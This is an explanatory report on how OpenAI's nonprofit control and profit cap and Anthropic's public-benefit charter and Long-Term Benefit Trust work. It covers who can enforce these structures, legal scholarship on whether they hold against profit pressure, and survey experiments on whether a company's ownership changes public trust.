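# Public and regulatory trust in AI companies under nonprofit control, profit caps and public-benefit charters

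## The legal forms AI companies use and who can enforce them

Some companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence have adopted unusual legal structures and told the public that these keep profit from overriding safety. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later ran its business under that nonprofit's control, with a limit on what investors could earn. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and a body of outside trustees elects most of its board.

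A company's legal form may give people a modest reason to trust it with powerful AI. Directors have the final say on whether to release a model or hold it back, and the legal form determines who picks them, who can remove them, whose interests they must serve and who can take them to court. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that AI may do great harm or good to people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain over it, and that the laws and customs that restrain other dangerous industries have not caught up. It therefore proposes changing the people to whom the company's directors answer.

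Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with loyalty and care toward an organisation, its purpose or its owners. A duty that nobody can enforce gives outsiders little reason for confidence, so who can enforce it matters as much as the duty itself.

### Ordinary corporations and public benefit corporations

Meta, the owner of Facebook and a developer of AI models, is an ordinary corporation. The law firm Akin Gump wrote in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) that directors of such companies have traditionally had a duty to maximise stockholder value. Lawyers disagree about how strict this duty is. Anthropic points out that, however strict it is, directors are under pressure to serve stockholders' financial interests because only stockholders can elect, remove and sue them. Stockholders' main legal tool is the derivative suit, which a stockholder brings on the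 company's behalf against those who run it. According to Open Casebook, a law textbook, Delaware law sets no minimum holding for bringing such a suit in an ordinary corporation.

Outsiders injured by the company can still sue, and regulators can still enforce the general law, but neither can hold the directors accountable for how they weigh safety against revenue. Stockholders who want more caution may not succeed either. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Meta spent years resisting shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject.

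Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has allowed companies to form as public benefit corporations (PBCs) since August 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's business has been one since October 2025.

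The duty to balance leaves directors wide discretion. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the affected people. They satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless a director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, for which a Delaware company cannot excuse its directors from paying damages. A board therefore has a good defence against investors if it delays a profitable model for safety's sake, and much the same defence if it rushes the model out.

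Only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance. Section 367 sets the threshold at 2% of the outstanding shares or, for a company listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and shares worth $2 million. In Justia's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019), the older wording applied only to derivative suits. The current text covers every type of action, so a stockholder can no longer avoid the threshold by bringing a different kind of suit.

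The $2 million alternative for listed companies lets far more shareholders sue. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83 a share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, about 24,100 shares meet the $2 million test, so any sizeable fund and a fair number of individuals could hold enough to sue. OpenAI has not listed and is not expected to before 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Until it lists, the 2% rule applies, and 2% is worth roughly $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation current during its 2026 trial. The nonprofit and Microsoft each hold well over that, but few other shareholders could reach it without joining forces.

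Reporting is also directed at stockholders. At least every two years, a PBC must give them a statement on its public benefit, measured against objectives and standards that its own board chooses. It need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it. A scholar of nonprofit accountability, in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, rightly stresses that the board decides how to weigh the competing interests, but the article also presents an annual public report as part of the PBC form. Delaware law does not require one; OpenAI owes one because California's attorney general asked for it.

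### A business under a nonprofit

A charity has no owners. Its directors owe duties to the organisation, its mission and the public it exists to benefit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI spells out these duties for OpenAI's nonprofit. From here on, nonprofit control means that a charity appoints the directors of a business and can overrule it on some or all matters.

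OpenAI is the leading example, and its structure has changed several times. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. On 11 March 2019 it announced a for-profit arm with capped returns. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan under which a PBC would run the business and the nonprofit would pursue charitable projects. On 5 May 2025 it reversed course and said the nonprofit would keep control, though OpenAI would still replace the capped returns with ordinary stock. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, when the business became OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

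The nonprofit had stronger control before that last date than after it. Under the 2019 arrangement, its board managed the business directly. OpenAI (2019) said that every investor and employee signed an agreement that the duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, even at the expense of their financial stake. Only a minority of the board could hold such stakes, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

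The Foundation now holds special Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and a right to remove them. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep that power even if it sold its entire 26% stake in the company. Shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee. On most questions, OpenAI Group's directors balance interests as any PBC's directors do, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. That restriction was one of the conditions on which the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not oppose the restructuring.

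An attorney general (AG) is a US state's chief law officer and also supervises charities on the public's behalf, since charities have no owners to do so. In California, few other parties can sue over a breach of charitable trust, and the members of the public whom the charity exists to serve are not listed among them. Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5142* lists the charity itself, its officers and directors, anyone with a property or contractual interest in the assets, and the AG or a private person whom the AG authorises.

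That section covers charities incorporated in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, so California's AG relies instead on a separate supervision statute that covers out-of-state charities doing business or holding assets in California. The extent of this authority was in question before the restructuring. OpenAI (2025), replying to a petition that urged the AG to act, noted the petition's arguments about the scope of the AG's authority and whether California or Delaware law should govern. The October 2025 memorandum of understanding (MOU) avoids part of that problem because OpenAI agreed in it that the Superior Court in San Francisco would settle any dispute over its terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced that Delaware's AG had separately issued a statement of no objection.

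An AG's authority over charities reaches OpenAI's business only through the nonprofit. If the Foundation's directors let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons, the AGs could in principle proceed against them for breach of duty, as Not For Private Gain argues. They could not use charity law to challenge an ordinary business decision by OpenAI Group. The California Attorney General (2022) told the state's supreme court that the office supervises well over 100,000 organisations, which limits the attention it can give each one. OpenAI is prominent enough to get more than its share, but a charity's beneficiaries cannot make the office act.

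Donors have also tried to enforce nonprofit commitments. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, argued in court that his gift created a charitable trust and that OpenAI breached it by turning to profit. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not decide the merits, as the National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026) explains.

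### How the profit cap worked

From 2019 to 2025 OpenAI combined nonprofit control with a capped-profit structure. The structure limited each investor's return to a fixed multiple of the investment (100 times for first-round investors), and any excess was to go to the nonprofit.

Suppose an investor puts in $10 million under that cap and $3 billion eventually falls due on the stake. The investor receives 100 × $10 million, or $1 billion, and the nonprofit receives the other $2 billion. If only $900 million fell due, the investor would receive all of it. In general, the investor receives the amount due or the investment times the cap multiple, whichever is smaller, and the nonprofit receives the rest. TechCrunch worked through an example with the same $10 million stake when OpenAI announced the scheme, and reported worries that the company would end up no different from other AI start-ups.

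The split depends heavily on the multiple. If it were 7 instead of 100, the investor would get $70 million of the same $3 billion and the nonprofit would get $2.93 billion. But OpenAI negotiated the multiple separately with each investor, and in 2019 it said only that it expected lower multiples in later rounds. In 2021 Altman described the cap as "single digits now". The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* interprets this as referring to new investments.

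The 2026 trial produced firmer numbers. A January 2023 Microsoft memo set a target return of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports the same target. That is about seven times the investment, which fits Altman's remark but not the "100 times" that some press accounts, including Business Standard's, attach to Microsoft's stake.

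The $92 billion cap on Microsoft's payouts was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of an inflation adjustment, until Microsoft had received it in full. The 20% increases alone would bring it to about $110 billion after one year and $191 billion after four. Money would be left for the charity only if the company's payouts grew faster than the cap.

The nonprofit also had to wait for the residual profits that the capped structure had promised it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk's side, explained that under the 2023 terms OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion before all holders had reached their targets. The nonprofit's share of that sum was $6.08 billion, or 2.2%. It would collect the residual profits only after that, and each annual increase in the investors' targets would have reduced them.

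OpenAI never published a schedule of the multiples it agreed with other investors, and the caps on the profit units it gave employees are not public either. Not For Private Gain observes that without those figures, outsiders cannot work out what the nonprofit gave up in October 2025, when it exchanged its claim on returns above the caps for the 26% stake and a warrant. The warrant gives it the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

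### A company with a special trust

Anthropic started with the PBC form and judged it insufficient. The form permits directors to weigh the public interest, but nobody who represents the public can require them to do so. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. They elect and can remove a majority of its directors, which was four of seven at the time of the listing. A separate share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

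The directors whom the trust elects owe the same duties as any PBC's directors. The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and its trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Most trusts have particular beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee who fails them. Because a purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, the trust agreement has to name enforcers. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by three of the lawyers who designed the arrangement, these are the company and groups of its stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. A sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can also amend the trust without the trustees' consent.

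The parties with an express right to sue the trustees are the company and its investors, which is odd for a body meant to offset investors' influence. Morley and colleagues present these provisions as accountability for the trustees and protection for stockholders, a reasonable aim when a handful of people who choose their own successors can appoint a board. But the provisions do not give the public an advocate, and the lawyers' account describes no equivalent to the attorney general's role for a charity.

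The trustees act through appointments. They cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes from the company's prospectus. They probably cannot sue over the balancing duty either, because the trust's single share carries no economic rights and is unlikely to meet the 2% or $2 million test. If Anthropic's board neglected the mission, the trustees could respond by replacing directors, so enforcement would depend on their willingness to do that.

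### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

Trust is the willingness to rely on someone, which is different from trustworthiness, or whether that reliance is deserved. A person who hears that a charity controls OpenAI may trust the company more without knowing that nearly all of the charity's directors also sit on the company's board. A well-designed safeguard may also earn no trust if nobody has heard of it.

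Legitimacy is the judgement that a body has a right to its power, whether or not one likes its decisions. Someone could think Anthropic's trustees are careful and honest but still object to a small private body choosing who directs a technology like AI, and better trustees would not answer that objection.

Five groups' judgements matter here, and each group expresses them differently. Members of the public answer surveys, often knowing little about the companies' structures. Regulators set conditions. California's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in reliance on what the company had told the office but reserved all rights, which is a guarded form of trust. Courts rule on the claims before them, and a finding that a plaintiff sued too late does not settle whether anyone is trustworthy. Investors who bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares accepted very little say in its affairs,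 but they may have bought because they expected the company to grow, despite its governance. Commentators usually know the documents best, but many of them took a side in the dispute before writing about it.

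## Why a nonprofit or a profit cap might earn trust, and why it might not

In 1980 Henry Hansmann, an American law professor, gave what became the standard explanation of why people trust nonprofits, known as contract-failure theory. It concerns cases where buyers cannot easily check the quality of what they pay for, such as when someone pays a charity to feed people in a distant famine or a nursing home to look after a confused parent.

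A seller in that position can charge for good quality, deliver poor quality and keep the difference. A contract does not help much, because the buyer cannot tell when the seller has broken it. In an ordinary business the difference goes to the owners, which gives them a reason to cheat. A nonprofit may make a profit but may not distribute it to the people who control the organisation. They can draw reasonable salaries, but whatever they save by skimping stays in the organisation. They therefore have less reason to skimp, and a buyer who understands this will prefer the nonprofit.

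*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, disputes the theory and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than businesses. It objects to comparing how much nonprofit and business managers would each gain from cheating. The objection seems sound, because managers weigh that gain against their own risk. A nonprofit manager with little to gain may still cheat if nobody is watching, while a business owner may pass up a large gain to protect a valuable reputation.

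*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, in the Michigan Law Review, would limit contract failure to donors, who pay for something that other people receive. If that is right, the idea of contract failure fits the early gifts to OpenAI better than it fits a ChatGPT subscription.

### Applying the theory to an AI developer

A ChatGPT user can judge whether an answer was useful but not whether OpenAI rushed its safety tests, so Hansmann's premise partly holds. But most of the people a dangerous model might harm are not customers, so they cannot protect themselves by choosing a nonprofit, as Hansmann's buyers do. Customers may also want a powerful model sooner and cheaper than is safe for everyone else, and a nonprofit that served them faithfully would provide it. Besides a ban on distributing profits, bystanders therefore need the organisation to owe its duty to a mission that includes them,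 and they need someone to enforce that duty.

The theory also assumes that the people running the organisation cannot take its profits. At OpenAI this stopped being true in 2019, when staff moved from the nonprofit to its new for-profit arm and received equity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that in February 2024 employees could sell their equity at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The nonprofit at the top still could not distribute profits, but most employees now stood to gain from rapid growth.

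OpenAI made the change because it needed capital. A nonprofit cannot sell shares in its profits, so it relies on gifts, loans and earnings, and OpenAI's board decided that gifts and grants would not pay for the work. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes how carefully OpenAI tried to bring in investors without giving them control. The nonprofit owned the general partner, the member that runs a limited partnership. OpenAI had investors agree that the mission came first, and warned them that the company might never make a profit and that they would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation".

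The profit cap was supposed to restore some of the restraint that OpenAI lost by taking investors, and in theory it could. Suppose a cautious plan would earn investors a certain $1.5 billion, while a reckless one has an even chance of earning them $4 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan earns $2 billion on average, so investors prefer it. If their returns are capped at $1 billion, the cautious plan earns them $1 billion and the reckless one averages only $500 million, so they prefer the cautious plan.

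This works only if the cap is low enough that investors might reach it. Investors who expect to stay below it keep every extra dollar, so they have the same incentives as ordinary shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* assumed that Microsoft's cap was 100 times its $13 billion investment, or $1.3 trillion, which would have had almost no effect on its incentives. The actual target was $92 billion, which Microsoft could reach if OpenAI did very well, though each annual increase would make that harder.

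### Who could undo each promise

Economists call a promise a credible commitment when whoever made it cannot break it or would be worse off for doing so. A company that merely announces that safety comes first can change its mind without penalty. Outsiders have more reason to believe a company that gives someone else the power to stop it, though much then depends on who holds that power and what they want.

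The profit cap was a contract between OpenAI and its investors and staff, nearly all of whom would gain from removing it, and the public was not a party to it. The nonprofit did stand to lose, so its board had to agree, and charity law required that it receive fair value. New investors pushed hard for the cap's removal. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 was to become debt unless the company converted to a more traditional form without caps. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school, reported that SoftBank could cut its $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI dropped the cap after six years, when keeping it had put this funding at risk.

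A charity's purpose is harder to abandon. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), describes it as a binding commitment to the public. In *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, she and Horwitz say that the law lets a charity give up the purposes governing its assets only in extraordinary circumstances, and that OpenAI's circumstances were not extraordinary.

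But a board can interpret a vague purpose broadly without abandoning it. The purpose clause in OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, which Aprill and colleagues quote, refers to technology that will benefit the public and to making it open source "when applicable", but does not mention safety. The mission in OpenAI's tax filings also changed, from advancing "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity in 2016 to building general-purpose AI that benefits humanity in 2021. A regulator would struggle to prove that any particular product launch fell outside wording like this.

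The nonprofit's directors could give up the board's control themselves, and in December 2024 they proposed to do so. They changed course after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which suggests that an outside enforcer had made control harder to give up. Employees and business partners could also override the board without changing any legal documents. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, about 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The nonprofit could not stop the people who knew how to build the models from working elsewhere, and the board gave way within days.

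*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, which Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic's listing, explains that a large enough majority of the company's stockholders can end its Long-Term Benefit Trust and remove the directors the trust appointed. The paper calls this a "kill switch". A member of the public who values the trust as a check on investors has to consider that those investors can abolish it.

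### Why some legal scholars expect the profit motive to win

*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), by the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, draws general lessons from the Altman affair. According to Matteo Gatti's 2024 review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the reasoning is that Microsoft had no formal say over OpenAI, but by hiring Altman and his team it could have acquired most of what made the company valuable without paying its shareholders. A better-drafted contract would not solve this, because investors would prefer competitors with vaguer commitments, and the companies with the strictest limits on profit would then have the least money.

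Tallarita also doubts that control helps when it is most needed. No contract can foresee everything, so company law gives someone the right to decide whatever the contracts leave open. The owner of a dangerous factory can use that right to close it, but a board may have no way to switch off an AI system that has become uncontrollable. He therefore wants governments to use the kind of controls they apply to nuclear weapons and biological hazards. This is a strong argument against relying on a board in an emergency, but a government that waited that long would be no better placed. The argument supports intervening before a company builds or releases such a system, when a board can still act too.

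Tallarita thinks boards can still be of some use in the meantime. In Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he says that a company serious about its social purpose must constrain executives as well as investors. Independence is not enough, because directors who don't gain from profit may not gain from safety either. He suggests outside scrutiny of their decisions, incentives tied to the social goal, and more directors who see the risks differently from the developers. He is most hopeful about making safety profitable.

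Tallarita took the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how public companies lose their social commitments under market pressure. Their argument starts with a takeover bid. Suppose a shareholder owns 1,000 shares and would give up $50,000 to keep the company's safeguards. A bidder who plans to scrap them offers $5 a share above the market price, so selling brings an extra $5,000. If the chance that this shareholder's decision settles the outcome is one in 10,000, refusing is worth only $5. Nearly everyone sells, including people who hope the bid will fail. Boards that want to keep control expect this and drop the safeguards first. Boards can also drop them without any bidder, because many directors believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value.

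Hart and Zingales suggested shielding boards from shareholders, for instance with a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic both took similar steps. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they guarded against the wrong people, ordinary shareholders rather than "superstakeholders", its term for indispensable employees and suppliers with large equity stakes. Superstakeholders can halt the company's work, whereas ordinary shareholders can only vote or sell. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

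The chapter acknowledges that its account of people's motives in 2023 is speculative. Employees could have backed Altman out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had behaved badly. Aprill and colleagues remark that the staff's protest letter might have meant more if the signatories had not stood to cash in on a company worth $80 billion to $90 billion. Outsiders cannot separate these motives, which is a drawback of paying staff in equity.

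The chapter also treated dispersed shareholders as almost no threat, because both companies were private when it appeared. Anthropic's listing makes it more like the companies Hart and Zingales had in mind. A hostile bidder would still have to persuade the founders, who hold most of the votes, but employees can now see the value of their shares change daily.

The remedies the chapter considers all have problems. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety targets, but someone has to measure safety, and a board that has drifted from the company's social purpose might set easy targets. Such awards also typically vest after three years, while some harms may take much longer to appear. A company could instead pay staff and suppliers with cash raised from bonds that it need not repay if it keeps its social commitments. But it would need lenders willing to lose money when it behaves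 well, and there probably aren't enough of them. The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI is a serious threat should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

### Can a charity's board control a business?

Charity law specialists have focused on what the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit can do. Aprill and colleagues argue that OpenAI's elaborate documents have no value unless those directors carry out their duties. A later interview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours quotes their conclusion that protecting the charity's interests would probably be "a heroic task" given the money at stake.

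In *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (2025), Michael Dorff, who teaches business law at UCLA, and the lawyer Tyler Whitmer objected that under OpenAI's revised plan of May 2025, the nonprofit could appoint the public benefit corporation's directors, but those directors could still choose profit over purpose. The attorneys general could enforce the mission's priority under the older structure through the nonprofit, which ran the business. Under the new structure, they might win a case against the nonprofit when it no longer had the power to carry out the court's orders.

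Both had signed an open letter against the restructuring, but their legal point does not depend on their sympathies. They asked OpenAI to write the mission's priority into the company's charter and to give an independent body the means to enforce it. The settlement of October 2025 gave the mission priority only on safety and security. This limit matters because decisions about how fast to expand or which products to build can affect safety without anyone labelling them safety decisions.

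### The case for imperfect constraints and ordinary shares

Chan Loui has criticized OpenAI but thinks partial control can be worth having. In 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, the interviewer points out that the nonprofit could previously instruct the business directly and would now be one shareholder among several. She replies that a deal could still put the nonprofit in charge of decisions affecting the technology, however much stock it owned. She thinks investors should accept this if the economic side became simpler. She told ProMarket that the nonprofit would need outsize voting rights on AI development and a way to stay fully informed about it.

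Her proposal separates control from money, and investors seem to mind losing control less than losing profit. They pressed OpenAI to remove its caps but accepted very little say over Anthropic. These are only two companies in an unusual boom, so the pattern may not last.

There is also some evidence that charities can run businesses well. Nonprofit control of firms, which Eldar and Orberg (2026) call "a fascinating anomaly", is rare in the United States, but foundations own many large companies in Europe. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews studies of these companies, including work by Hansmann himself, which find that they are fairly profitable and seem socially valuable. They do better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers. OpenAI does not follow that model closely. Jones, in *Enterprise Foundations*, sees no reason why a charity-controlled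 company cannot serve both shareholders and the public, but notes that OpenAI's two boards overlap. It is also unclear how far findings from established European firms apply to a company that must raise tens of billions of dollars.

OpenAI argues that it cannot pursue its mission on donations and capped-return investment alone, because they could not cover the cost of building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI added that a large shareholding would give the nonprofit more resources. If the most advanced models carry the greatest risks, a cautious company that falls behind has less influence over how anyone handles those risks.

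This argument has some merit, and the investors' conditions show that the pressure was real. But OpenAI had also raised about $13 billion from Microsoft under the cap, so capped returns did not keep large investors away. The company could also use the need to stay at the frontier as a reason to give up any other safeguard that investors dislike. Outsiders would have more reason to accept the argument from a company that had said in advance which safeguards it would keep even if that meant falling behind.

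Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite failure, in which those who guard the mission do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee a permanent right to keep selling. Fried and Reiter put Altman's dismissal in the same category because it nearly wiped out investors and may have left OpenAI less safe after cautious researchers departed.

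Two episodes cannot establish how often this happens. Fried and Reiter also count harm to investors as a failure in itself, which the public might not. Still, the episodes show that having the power to block a decision is a poor predictor of whether using it will work. Fried and Reiter's preferred remedy, the kill switch, makes investors safer by making the commitment to everyone else easier to break, and no design they discuss avoids this trade-off.

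### Why more trust is not always better

A company has an interest in winning as much trust as it can, but the public is better off with calibrated trust, which matches how far the company deserves it. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) summarises an argument to this effect by Madalina Busuioc and Martino Maggetti (2026), who reject maximum trust as an unqualified goal of AI governance. They would base trust on how vulnerable people are, whether they can hold the organisation accountable, and whether it has shown that it is trustworthy.

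Too much trust can cancel out a safeguard that works. Suppose a company would rush out an unsafe model 30% of the time, and a regulator's inspections catch half of these cases, so that 15% get through. The company then adopts a structure that cuts the rate to 20%. If the regulator is so impressed that it stops inspecting, all 20% get through, and the public is less safe than before. Too little trust also does damage, because a company that gets no credit for binding itself has less reason to accept the limits.

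Flanders and Nungsari warn against treating trust in an AI system's competence, in technology companies, in regulators and in scientists as interchangeable. Someone may distrust OpenAI but accept its restructuring because they trust the attorneys general who set the conditions. Another person may trust the company's researchers but not its board. Flanders and Nungsari also cite research on content moderation showing that people can welcome AI because they distrust human institutions.

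In a study of 40,960 people in 24 country samples of the World Values Survey, general optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of whether people thought AI was good for humanity. The question did not cover particular companies or how they are owned, so favourable answers are weak evidence of whether a nonprofit parent or a profit cap has earned anyone's trust.

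## Experiments on whether ownership changes what people trust

An experiment can separate the effect of a company's legal form on people's trust from the effect of their other opinions of it. Researchers describe an organisation to randomly assigned groups, change only the words about its ownership, and compare the answers. No published experiment seems to have told some people that a nonprofit controls an AI developer, that the developer caps investors' returns or that it is a public benefit corporation, and then measured trust or support for regulation. The available evidence comes from studies of hospitals, laptop bags and fair-trade coffee.

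The closest experiment on AI companies varied their conduct rather than their ownership. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) had people rate imaginary companies that differed in transparency, concern for society, the standards they followed, their training data and the reliability of their technology. Each attribute had three levels, which made 243 possible companies, and each participant rated 40, the first 13 as practice. Transparency and concern for society raised trust the most. People also preferred companies that followed national or international standards to those that set their own, which suggests that they value outside constraints. But the descriptions did not mention anyone checking compliance, so the study did not test whether people care about enforcement.

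### Explaining nonprofit ownership

Hansmann's theory suits health care because patients often cannot judge their treatment. In an experiment within a national survey, Schlesinger, Mitchell and Gray (2004), in *Restoring Public Legitimacy to the Nonprofit Sector*, gave some respondents extra information about ownership. Most Americans believed that ownership affects medical care, but about a third did not understand what ownership meant, and this group viewed nonprofits much less favourably. The extra information improved expectations of nonprofits, though how much depended on the explanation, the aspect of care and what people already understood.

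*They Just Don't Understand* (Snibbe, 2005) gives the sample as 5,000 privately insured Americans. It reports that people who already knew something about nonprofits liked them more after reading the explanation, while people who had not understood them liked them even less. The two accounts can both be right, because if two-thirds of people gain three points and one-third lose three, the average still rises by one. Schlesinger speculated that explaining a subject to people who know nothing about it may just antagonise them.

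This should worry a company that hopes to win trust by publicising its structure, because the people who reacted worst in this study were those who had never heard of the structure, and they are the people the company most needs to reach. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is also much harder to explain than a nonprofit hospital.

### Warmth, competence and willingness to buy

Schlesinger told Snibbe that people thought nonprofits were more humane and fair but that for-profits gave better care, though he knew of no evidence that for-profits did. *Nonprofits Are Seen as Warm and For-Profits as Competent* (Aaker, Vohs and Mogilner, 2010) found the same split with consumer products. Participants at Stanford University read about a laptop bag from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Half saw the address mozilla.org at the top of the questionnaire and half saw mozilla.com. They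 then rated Mozilla from 1 to 7 on several traits, including warm, kind and generous for a warmth score and competent, effective and efficient for a competence score.

The .org group rated Mozilla as warmer than the .com group did (4.22 against 3.64) but less competent (5.29 against 5.64). A follow-up study got similar results using the words "nonprofit" and "for-profit" instead of the web addresses. Two further experiments used other products and also asked whether people wanted to buy them.

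These gaps are calculated from the published averages and shown in the table in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The warmth figures cover all participants, but for the last two products, the competence and buying figures cover only people who saw nothing meant to make the seller look more competent.

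| Product and sample in Aaker and colleagues | Nonprofit's lead in warmth | For-profit's lead in competence | For-profit's lead in willingness to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla bag, web address (127 people) | 0.57 | 0.37 | – |
| Mozilla bag, ownership in words (123) | 0.38 | 0.35 | – |
| World of Good laptop bags (125) | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| gDitty activity tracker (154) | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

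The World of Good experiment matters most for AI companies because it also varied the seller's credibility. Some participants read an endorsement from the Wall Street Journal, and others read the same endorsement from the Detroit Free Press, which people in a pretest had rated less credible. Participants preferred to buy from the for-profit when the endorsement came from the Free Press, but preferred the nonprofit by 0.75 standard deviations when it came from the Journal. Few people doubt that OpenAI can build a capable model, so a nonprofit parent might make it seem warmer without making it seem less competent.

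The competence score predicted willingness to buy, but the warmth score did not. Shoppers therefore paid little attention to warmth, the quality that a nonprofit parent is supposed to signal. Warmth might matter more to people who are asked whether a company would endanger strangers.

These experiments were small, and several results barely reached statistical significance, so the true effects may be smaller. Aaker and colleagues also found that people thought the .com version of Mozilla was greedier, which bears directly on AI companies' claims about profit. But they tested 34 other traits and found differences on two, and chance alone would produce one or two.

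The web addresses also did little to change what people believed about Mozilla's ownership. When asked whether Mozilla was a for-profit organisation, the .org group averaged 4.95 out of 7, so most of them probably still thought it was. A clearer description might have had a larger effect, although there was no larger effect in the follow-up that stated the ownership outright.

### The belief that profit comes at society's expense

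Warmth is only loosely related to safety, but Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron (2017) asked more directly about harm in *Anti-Profit Beliefs*. Across seven studies, they found that people see profit as conflicting with the social good. In one, participants thought imaginary organisations did more harm when they were described as "for-profit" rather than "non-profit".

A blog post about an early draft, *The Psychology of People Against Profit*, lists five scenarios the researchers used. One organisation sold donated blood plasma to hospitals, and another made high-interest loans to poor people in developing countries. The others sold crafts, medical technology and fair-trade coffee. Only the organisation's label changed, and participants judged the same conduct differently depending on who might profit from it.

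In the draft, participants also rated 40 large American companies. The more profit they thought a company made, the less valuable to society they rated it, with a correlation of −0.62, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation with the companies' actual profits was almost as strong, at −0.57, which suggests that the result doesn't arise only because people assume that companies they dislike make too much money. About 30% of participants rated the more profitable companies as more valuable.

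A profit cap might reassure people, since they seem to object to large profits as well as to the profit motive. But a cap of 100 times the original investment could just as easily draw attention to how much investors stand to make. Smith (2017) reported research finding that people were less likely to think a business with a social mission was greedy if it was open about how much money supported the cause and how much it kept. OpenAI kept most of its cap multiples private, so it could not fully benefit from such openness. The same research found that people were less willing to support a nonprofit with a poor reputation than a business with a social mission.

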